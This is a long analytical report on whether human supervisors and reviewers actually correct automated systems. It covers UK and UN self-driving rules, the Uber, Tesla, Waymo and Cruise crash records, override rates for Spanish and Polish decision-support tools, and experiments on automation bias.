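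The user-in-charge's immunity covers only how the car drives. A drunk user-in-charge can still commit an offence, because the law otherwise treats that person as the driver. Users also remain responsible for unpaid tolls and, if they leave the car, for where it is parked. They lose their immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

The Act also protects people who take over in a situation the car has created. If the car pulls out in front of a lorry and then hands over control, the driver is not guilty of an offence that results from the car's mistake, provided they then drive as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver. But a person who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so the case could depend on a reliable record of when the system was on.

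These rules concern criminal liability. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, compensation claims go first to the insurer, as JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains.

The Act does not set a length for the transition period, but it must be "long enough" for the user to prepare and take control, and the car must drive safely throughout. The government has raised the possibility of a minimum length, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. The length will matter more than it does in Regulation 157, where the car is only allowed to start stopping after ten seconds, because the end of the Act's transition period can return criminal liability to someone who has not yet taken control. A period based on the average driver would be unfair to slower drivers, although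 they would keep their immunity for anything caused by the car's failure to deal safely with their lack of response.

None of this applies on the road yet. The government cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect, which requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published for consultation in June, contains a draft statement proposing that self-driving cars be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft leaves the safety of handovers to other rules. The consultation closed on 9 September, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

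Restrictions on marketing will come sooner, on 7 January 2027. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), they are meant to distinguish clearly between cars that drive themselves and cars that only assist the driver. This matters for controllability because a driver who believes a Level 2 car is self-driving has little reason to watch the road.

### The new UN rules

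The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. The UK government expected the UN regulation to come into force in early 2027.

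Both put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must run a safety management system, test the car in simulations, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case showing that the system can handle the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting on safety once the cars are in use. As in the British draft, the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer therefore cannot justify a weak system by arguing that a person might correct it, unless it also shows that the handover is safe.

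Driver assistance systems, by contrast, help with steering and speed but do not take over the driving. Another UN regulation covers them, and in the version published on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible.

The new regulation could also change the handover rules for lane keeping systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new regulation. Their manufacturers would have to meet the new regulation's requirements for handovers and failures instead of the old ten-second minimum. The UN rules govern whether a car can be approved, so national laws such as the British Act would still determine who is prosecuted if a handover goes wrong.

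## Crashes under human supervision and the record of driverless cars

Car engineers give a fault a lower risk rating if they expect the driver to correct it in time. In 2018 a test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian even though a trained operator sat in the driver's seat with working brakes, and similar failures have occurred in privately owned Teslas. Waymo's robotaxis, which have nobody in the driver's seat, crash less often than human drivers. The supervised and driverless cars differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that a supervising driver adds nothing.

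### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

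| Seconds before impact | Self-driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes this to an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes this to a bicycle | Still looking down |
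| 1.5 | Changes this to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes this to a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The system detected her early enough to stop but failed to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and bicycles as travelling along their lane, so most of the time it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

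Uber had also restricted the system's braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very sudden increase in braking, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator during that second. It then braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

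The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. Braking at a steady 7 m/s² from that point would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But even without the one-second delay, the limit on sudden braking would have prevented most of that reduction.

The design left such emergencies to the operator. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Drivers in urgent takeover experiments needed 2.25 seconds on average, so the margin was narrow, although someone already watching the road should be faster.

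This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. Operators can therefore supervise software less closely as it becomes more reliable.

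Uber had made supervision harder and removed other safeguards:

- About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet.
- It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.
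- It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash.

In Volvo's simulations, a car with its standard braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that an unmodified Volvo with an inattentive driver might have been safer than Uber's version, which relied on a human in place of that braking system.

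Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator and Volvo's braking and removed the one-second delay. It also installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

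### Tesla's Autopilot

Uber's operator was an employee with at least three weeks' training, but Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, relies on ordinary car owners to supervise it. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, investigated whether they do and published its findings in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

The agency analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside about half of them, for example because it had too little data, Autopilot was not in use or another vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

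| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the collision | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions, such as rain | 145 |

At least 13 crashes involving Autopilot were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent role. Autopilot did enough of the driving to make people trust it, but its checks on their attention were too weak.

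The 111 accidental disengagements involve a different problem with override. A driver can disengage the automated steering with a small movement of the wheel without realising it, leaving nobody steering. Easy override is valuable in an emergency, but the driver also has to know who is in control.

These figures are better evidence about controllability than about crash risk. In 211 crashes, the driver had time to act but did nothing or too little. The figures do not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because they include neither the distance driven nor a comparison group.

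In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot. The company acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and improved its warnings to drivers. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, the agency opened a query into whether the recall had worked. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

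A jury has since divided the blame for an earlier crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee's Tesla went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he looked for a phone he had dropped. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

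Tesla maintains that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when several outside groups backed the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, joined by Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

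If manufacturers need only match industry practice, as the Chamber argues, a company whose system invites unusually high trust has little legal reason to monitor drivers more closely than its competitors do.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, runs Level 4 robotaxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, compares 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployment or suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash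 was significantly more common.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human injury rate is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. The conclusion does not depend on this adjustment, because without it the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%.

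Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, instead read descriptions of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Their paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and slightly above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

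Insurance data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues found little sign that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on only 13 crashes.

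Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence about deaths because, at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce only about one. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the study's 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars affect comparisons of injuries more than comparisons of overall crash rates.

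The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's cars could easily beat this average and still fall short of the competent and careful driver in the new UN rules. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results may not apply elsewhere, or to other companies' software.

### Remote staff and the Cruise crash

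A car with nobody at the wheel can get human help over a data connection. In remote operation, a person steers and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance, the car keeps control and a person answers questions or suggests what to do, for example when roadworks block a lane. Waymo uses remote assistance, and its software can reject a suggestion. Teoh and colleagues note that federal crash records do not distinguish between the two.

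Remote assistance suits problems that can wait, such as when the car has stopped behind a fallen tree. It is too slow when a child runs into the road, because a car at 30 mph travels 134 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might need to look at the camera images and reply. The same car can therefore have a human in the loop for an unusual route but not for an emergency.

An assistant also depends on the car to recognise a problem, or on someone else to report it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

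Someone in the driver's seat would probably have realised that a person might be under the car and kept it still. A remote assistant had only seconds to stop it, and the software had not identified an injured person who needed help. To respond better, the car would have needed a rule already in its software to stay put after hitting a pedestrian.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. Most research on driverless safety depends on reports that companies write, so the omission also raises doubts about the reliability of that research.

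Even honest crash reports can leave it unclear who struck whom. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' written descriptions. Coded data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this gap to the way companies describe their own crashes, and therefore used the coded data for the main analysis of who struck whom.

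### Why the two records cannot be compared directly

Autopilot's 467 crashes and Waymo's low crash rate come from different kinds of driving, so comparing them doesn't show whether cars are safer without a supervising driver. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the study excluded freeways. Owners can use Autopilot at freeway speeds, where mistakes are more dangerous.

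Crash locations can also be misleading about risk. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that crashes of driver-supervised cars were more common on expressways, on straight roads and at night than crashes of other vehicles. The paper suggests that this may reflect where people use these systems and how much they trust them there, not a higher risk.

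Reporting also differs. Until June 2025, companies running driverless cars had to report even very minor contact. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined. Human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). NHTSA compiled its Autopilot cases from company reports, owners' complaints and news stories, so its total is neither a full count nor a random sample.

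The most serious gap is mileage, which companies do not have to publish and Waymo publishes only for driverless trips. The IIHS researchers found 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes under human supervision as well as the 64 without it. These could have allowed a comparison of Waymo's cars with and without a supervisor, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars without knowing how far they drove.

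Even that comparison could mislead, because companies tend to remove the supervisor once the software is good enough. Suppose early software makes 10 dangerous mistakes per million miles and a supervisor corrects 80% of them, leaving 2. Later software makes 1 mistake per million miles and drives alone. The driverless car has half as many uncorrected mistakes, even though the supervisor was useful. A fair test would run the same software on the same roads with and without a supervisor, but this would be unethical with software as unreliable as Uber's.

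### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

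The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this argument. Only the operator faced criminal charges, although Uber had chosen the braking rules, disabled Volvo's safety system and removed the second operator. She could not change any of those decisions, and the job itself encouraged complacency.

The usual reply is that a driver who accepts the role remains responsible for it. The operator knew that Uber prohibited phones and could have put hers away. McGee knew that his car needed a driver. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

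This reply is convincing about choices such as watching a television show. It is much weaker when an attentive person misses a fault that gives no warning, or has half a second to respond, because accepting a task does not make someone able to do it. The driver's responsibility also does not cancel the company's, because the company can foresee lapses across thousands of drivers and design for them. The Benavides jury's division of responsibility between McGee and Tesla reflects this better than the outcome in Tempe, whatever the right percentages are.

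Even if the driver is fully and legally responsible for a crash, this does not show that drivers usually prevent such crashes. A car's risk class should depend on how often someone intervenes in time, so a classification scheme should not lower it just because the driver is legally responsible.

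## Whether people correct decision-support systems: field records and experiments

Offices that use decision-support software can log every case in which an official departs from its output, whereas a driver who corrects a car's mistake usually leaves no public record. The override rate, which is the share of outputs that officials change, is known for systems used in Spain and Poland. In both countries, officials accepted at least 95% of these systems' outputs.

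### Domestic violence scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer enters the woman's answers to a fixed questionnaire, and the software produces a risk score that guides how she is protected. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, officers discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time. Women with the highest scores may get an alarm button or a guard at their home.

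Officers can raise a score if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), an article in The Star carrying New York Times findings, reports that officials gave about the same figure a decade later. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also includes the figure. All three figures may come from the 2014 study, so they are weak evidence about what officers do now.

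The outcomes are troubling but hard to interpret. About 8% of women whom the software rated at negligible risk reported being harmed again, compared with 14% of those rated at low risk. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women who had been assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

That is 56% of the reviewed killings, but the scores may still be useful. Suppose 80% of all women assessed were rated negligible or low. The other 20% would then account for 44% of the killings, and their risk of being killed would be about three times that of the women rated lower. The software would be sorting women correctly on average but still leaving many of those in mortal danger with the least protection, and in these cases an officer's override could save a life.

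According to a text in the AI Incident Database, Eticas found that officers raised scores even less often when they felt overworked. Eticas also warned that without clear instructions on when to intervene, a woman's score could depend on which officer took her case. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed knew their score, and a woman who doesn't know she was rated low-risk can't explain to the police why that rating is wrong.

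According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Spain's Interior Ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments since 2007. This is a fair objection to generalising from the women's answers, but it is less convincing from the ministry because it had refused Eticas access to the data on those assessments.

### Profiles of the unemployed in Poland

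From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the system used 24 data points on each person, taken from registration data and a computer-based interview. Profile I was for people likely to find work quickly. Profile II, the largest group, could apply for the widest range of help. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties, such as addiction or chronic illness, and in practice job centres offered them little. According to the Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), 38% of local offices had no programme for this group.

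The software only recommended a profile, and the clerk made the final choice. In early statistics, clerks overrode the recommendation in just under 1 in 100 cases, and a later figure was still below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. The rules also encouraged clerks to accept the recommendation, because they could change a profile only in exceptional circumstances and had to give a reason only if they disagreed with the software.

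The people being profiled had even less influence. They could ask for a new profile only if their situation had changed, so someone the software had profiled incorrectly from the start could not get the result corrected.

The override rate probably understates how much people influenced the results, because it would not include cases where someone chose answers to get a particular profile. Some clerks did this. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) describes some unemployed people doing the same once the questionnaire had begun to circulate online. They gave the answers that led to profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them.

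In a 2016 government survey of 327 Polish job centres, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Poland's audit office found that many people had not understood some of the profiling questions. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use, and profiling ended in June 2019.

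Poland kept the questionnaire as an optional aid, and Flaszyńska notes that the formula behind its two main scales stayed the same. But clerks no longer have to calculate a score, and they can offer any form of help whatever the result. This made the software less dangerous without requiring clerks to get better at spotting its mistakes.

### Reading an override rate

An override rate includes both corrections of wrong outputs and changes to right ones. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers override a share *c* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones, the override rate is *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. Very different values of *e*, *c* and *f* can give the same rate. In the following example, two offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the system in 50.

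| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 45 | 10 |
| Right outputs changed to wrong ones | 5 | 40 |
| Errors left after review | 10 | 230 |

Staff at two offices could both accept 95% of their system's recommendations, even if Office A has a good system and excellent reviewers while Office B has a poor system and reviewers who make the results worse.

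Given an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong, the override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors reviewers can have caught. If 10% of VioGén's scores were wrong, officers who changed 5% of them could have corrected at most half of the errors. At the same error rate, Polish clerks who changed 1% of profiles could have corrected at most a tenth.

To find out more, an agency would have to examine cases its staff accepted as well as those they changed. It could have a second official assess a random sample without seeing the software's output, then investigate the disagreements. It could also plant errors to measure *c* and correct outputs to measure *f*.

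The outcome of a case does not always show whether the score was right. If the police guard a woman with a high score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the guard may have worked. In Poland, it was unclear what would count as a wrong profile, because the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed these targets to 70% and 15%, so a person could move to another profile even if their chances of finding work had stayed the same.

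### Whether officials override the right cases

American courts offer better data because they often assign cases to judges more or less at random. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this to study judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

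Most of these judges would have made better decisions if they had overridden the system less often. An agency that only encouraged its staff to disagree with the system more often could easily make its decisions worse. It would do better to find out whose overrides help and what those people know or do differently.

The most encouraging field evidence comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they could consult the caller's account and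 the family's records. It is much easier to notice a wrong score with a separate source of information than from the score alone.

Later research on similar tools is less encouraging. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper, uses US child protection data from 2010 to 2023 to compare changes in places that adopted screening algorithms with changes elsewhere. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. According to the paper, this is because staff under time pressure come to follow the algorithm by default, and their work shifts from analysing cases to verifying outputs and handling exceptions.

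A fall in confirmed cases does not directly prove this. Investigators also decide whether to confirm a case, so they may have changed their standards, or the algorithm may have sent them different families. The two findings are also compatible, since staff might notice an obviously wrong score and still stop analysing ordinary cases.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can measure both failures separately. The EDPS cites *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

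| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those mammograms right. Experience made almost no difference to how often people departed from correct suggestions, which was nearly a fifth of the time in all three groups.

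The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. The very experienced radiologists were right overall in about 0.7 × 82.3% + 0.3 × 45.5% = 71% of cases, so their review improved the result by about one percentage point. The inexperienced ones were right in about 62% and would have done better by accepting every suggestion. A real product should be wrong much less often, which would make it even harder for reviewers to improve on, as the calculation in the first section showed. However, radiologists sometimes disagree about the right category, so some of the departures from correct suggestions may have been harmless.

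Language models now give doctors a fluent explanation, whereas the radiologists in the 2023 study saw only a category. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. All of the doctors had been trained to use AI and to evaluate its output critically.

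That trial used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the model's age matters less than it would in a test of its accuracy, because the researchers wrote the errors. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but doctors who rarely see a mistake may become complacent, like the operator in the Uber crash.

Reviewers are no more reliable at stopping discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Some put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Participants' own biases also influenced their decisions, and a reviewer who shares the system's bias has no reason to see its output as a mistake.

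*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The bias came from the software, even though a person formally made each decision.

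*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest review of the earlier research, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

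The apparent success of human review therefore depends on what it is compared with. A hospital that gives its doctors a diagnostic tool can expect better diagnoses than before, but a regulator deciding whether to lower the tool's risk class needs to know whether the doctors make its output safer. The average result gives little reason to assume they do. Most of these experiments used models much weaker than today's. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more reviewers will be working under the conditions in which people and AI together did worse than AI alone.

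### Measures that help reviewers

Making people decide before they see the software's answer is one of the better-supported ways to reduce how often they follow wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design, along with designs that made people wait for the advice or request it. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, which is a problem for companies that let staff choose their software.

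Deciding before seeing a system's advice can make people more likely to reject correct advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. They did not take longer, which counters the common objection that deciding first slows people down.

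How much general scepticism helps depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose deciding first makes reviewers reject an additional 10% of outputs, right and wrong alike. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers correct 5 more errors but overturn 95 more correct outputs. If all errors are equally harmful, deciding first reduces total harm only when the system is wrong more than half the time. The balance could be different for VioGén, because an unnecessary alarm button is far less harmful than a missed threat to someone's life.

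*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from showing confidence or explanations. In principle, confidence scores should help with both failures, because reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful outputs. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that reviewers have nothing to add in the cases where the system's confidence is low. Confidence scores also do not flag errors the system makes with high confidence.

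Extra time seems to help if reviewers get it in the right cases. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) gave people longer when the AI was less confident, which made them less likely to stick to its wrong answers. The reports from Spain and Poland also attribute low override rates to workload, but their evidence is what staff told researchers, not a comparison of busy and quiet offices.

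Of the measures that many rules require, training has the weakest record. Dratsch and colleagues recommended it, together with confidence levels, but their experiment tested neither. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained and still did worse when the advice was wrong, though the trial had no untrained group, so training may have kept them from doing even worse. In the hiring experiment, people who first took a test of their own implicit biases were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The effect is modest and may fade once the test is no longer recent.

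### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) concludes from this kind of evidence that laws should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works. The paper examines 41 policies and finds that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed and controversial systems without fixing them.

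The second flaw, the more original part of the argument, is that promising to have an official make every final decision can satisfy critics enough for an agency to adopt a tool they consider too inaccurate or unfair for decisions about, say, prison or benefits. The official then follows the tool most of the time. When it causes harm, the vendor can say the tool only gave advice, and the agency can blame the official. On this account, a useless reviewer is worse than none, because the agency might not have been allowed to use the tool without the promise of review.

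Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then be able to review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Poland could have met part of this burden fairly cheaply. In 2013 the ministry tested the profiling questionnaire on nearly 6,000 unemployed people in 24 job centres. It could have had experienced advisers assess some of them independently, then checked whether clerks corrected the software where the advisers disagreed with it. A result like the later override rate would have been a warning before the system went nationwide.

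The main objection to Green's standard is that it may be too demanding. Officials also make mistakes without software, and the experiments suggest that people usually decide better with AI than alone. If an agency had to prove that its reviewers catch most errors before it could use a helpful tool, it might have to keep a worse process. But the agency could still justify the tool under Green's scheme by showing that the tool and its reviewers together outperform the existing process, as long as it stopped claiming that the reviewers make the tool safe.

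Votes and public consultations are also poorly suited to judging an experiment on reviewers, and few members of the public will read the study. The stronger reason to seek public approval is that some objections don't concern error rates. Polish voters, for example, might have rejected a plan to offer almost nothing to the hardest cases, even if the software had identified those cases accurately.

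Green's argument is about governments, but he has applied similar reasoning to companies. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says that people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and little time, and may not be good at judging such decisions in the first place.

### Accountability and dignity

Some defenders of human review give reasons other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify several jobs that a person in an automated process might do, including correcting errors, taking responsibility, justifying the decision to those it affects, and protecting their dignity. The EDPS quotes their warning that a badly designed combination of human and machine can foster "the worst of both worlds", with human bias and slowness added to a machine's inflexibility. Crootof and colleagues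 want lawmakers to decide which job the person is supposed to do and then make it possible to do it.

Human review is meant to provide accountability, because an official, unlike a program, can be questioned, disciplined or called as a witness. This works only if the official has real control. Otherwise the official takes the blame for failures they could not prevent, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Poland's rules also biased clerks towards agreeing with the software, since they had to explain only their disagreements. Requiring reasons for a sample of agreements as well would remove some of this bias but add paperwork.

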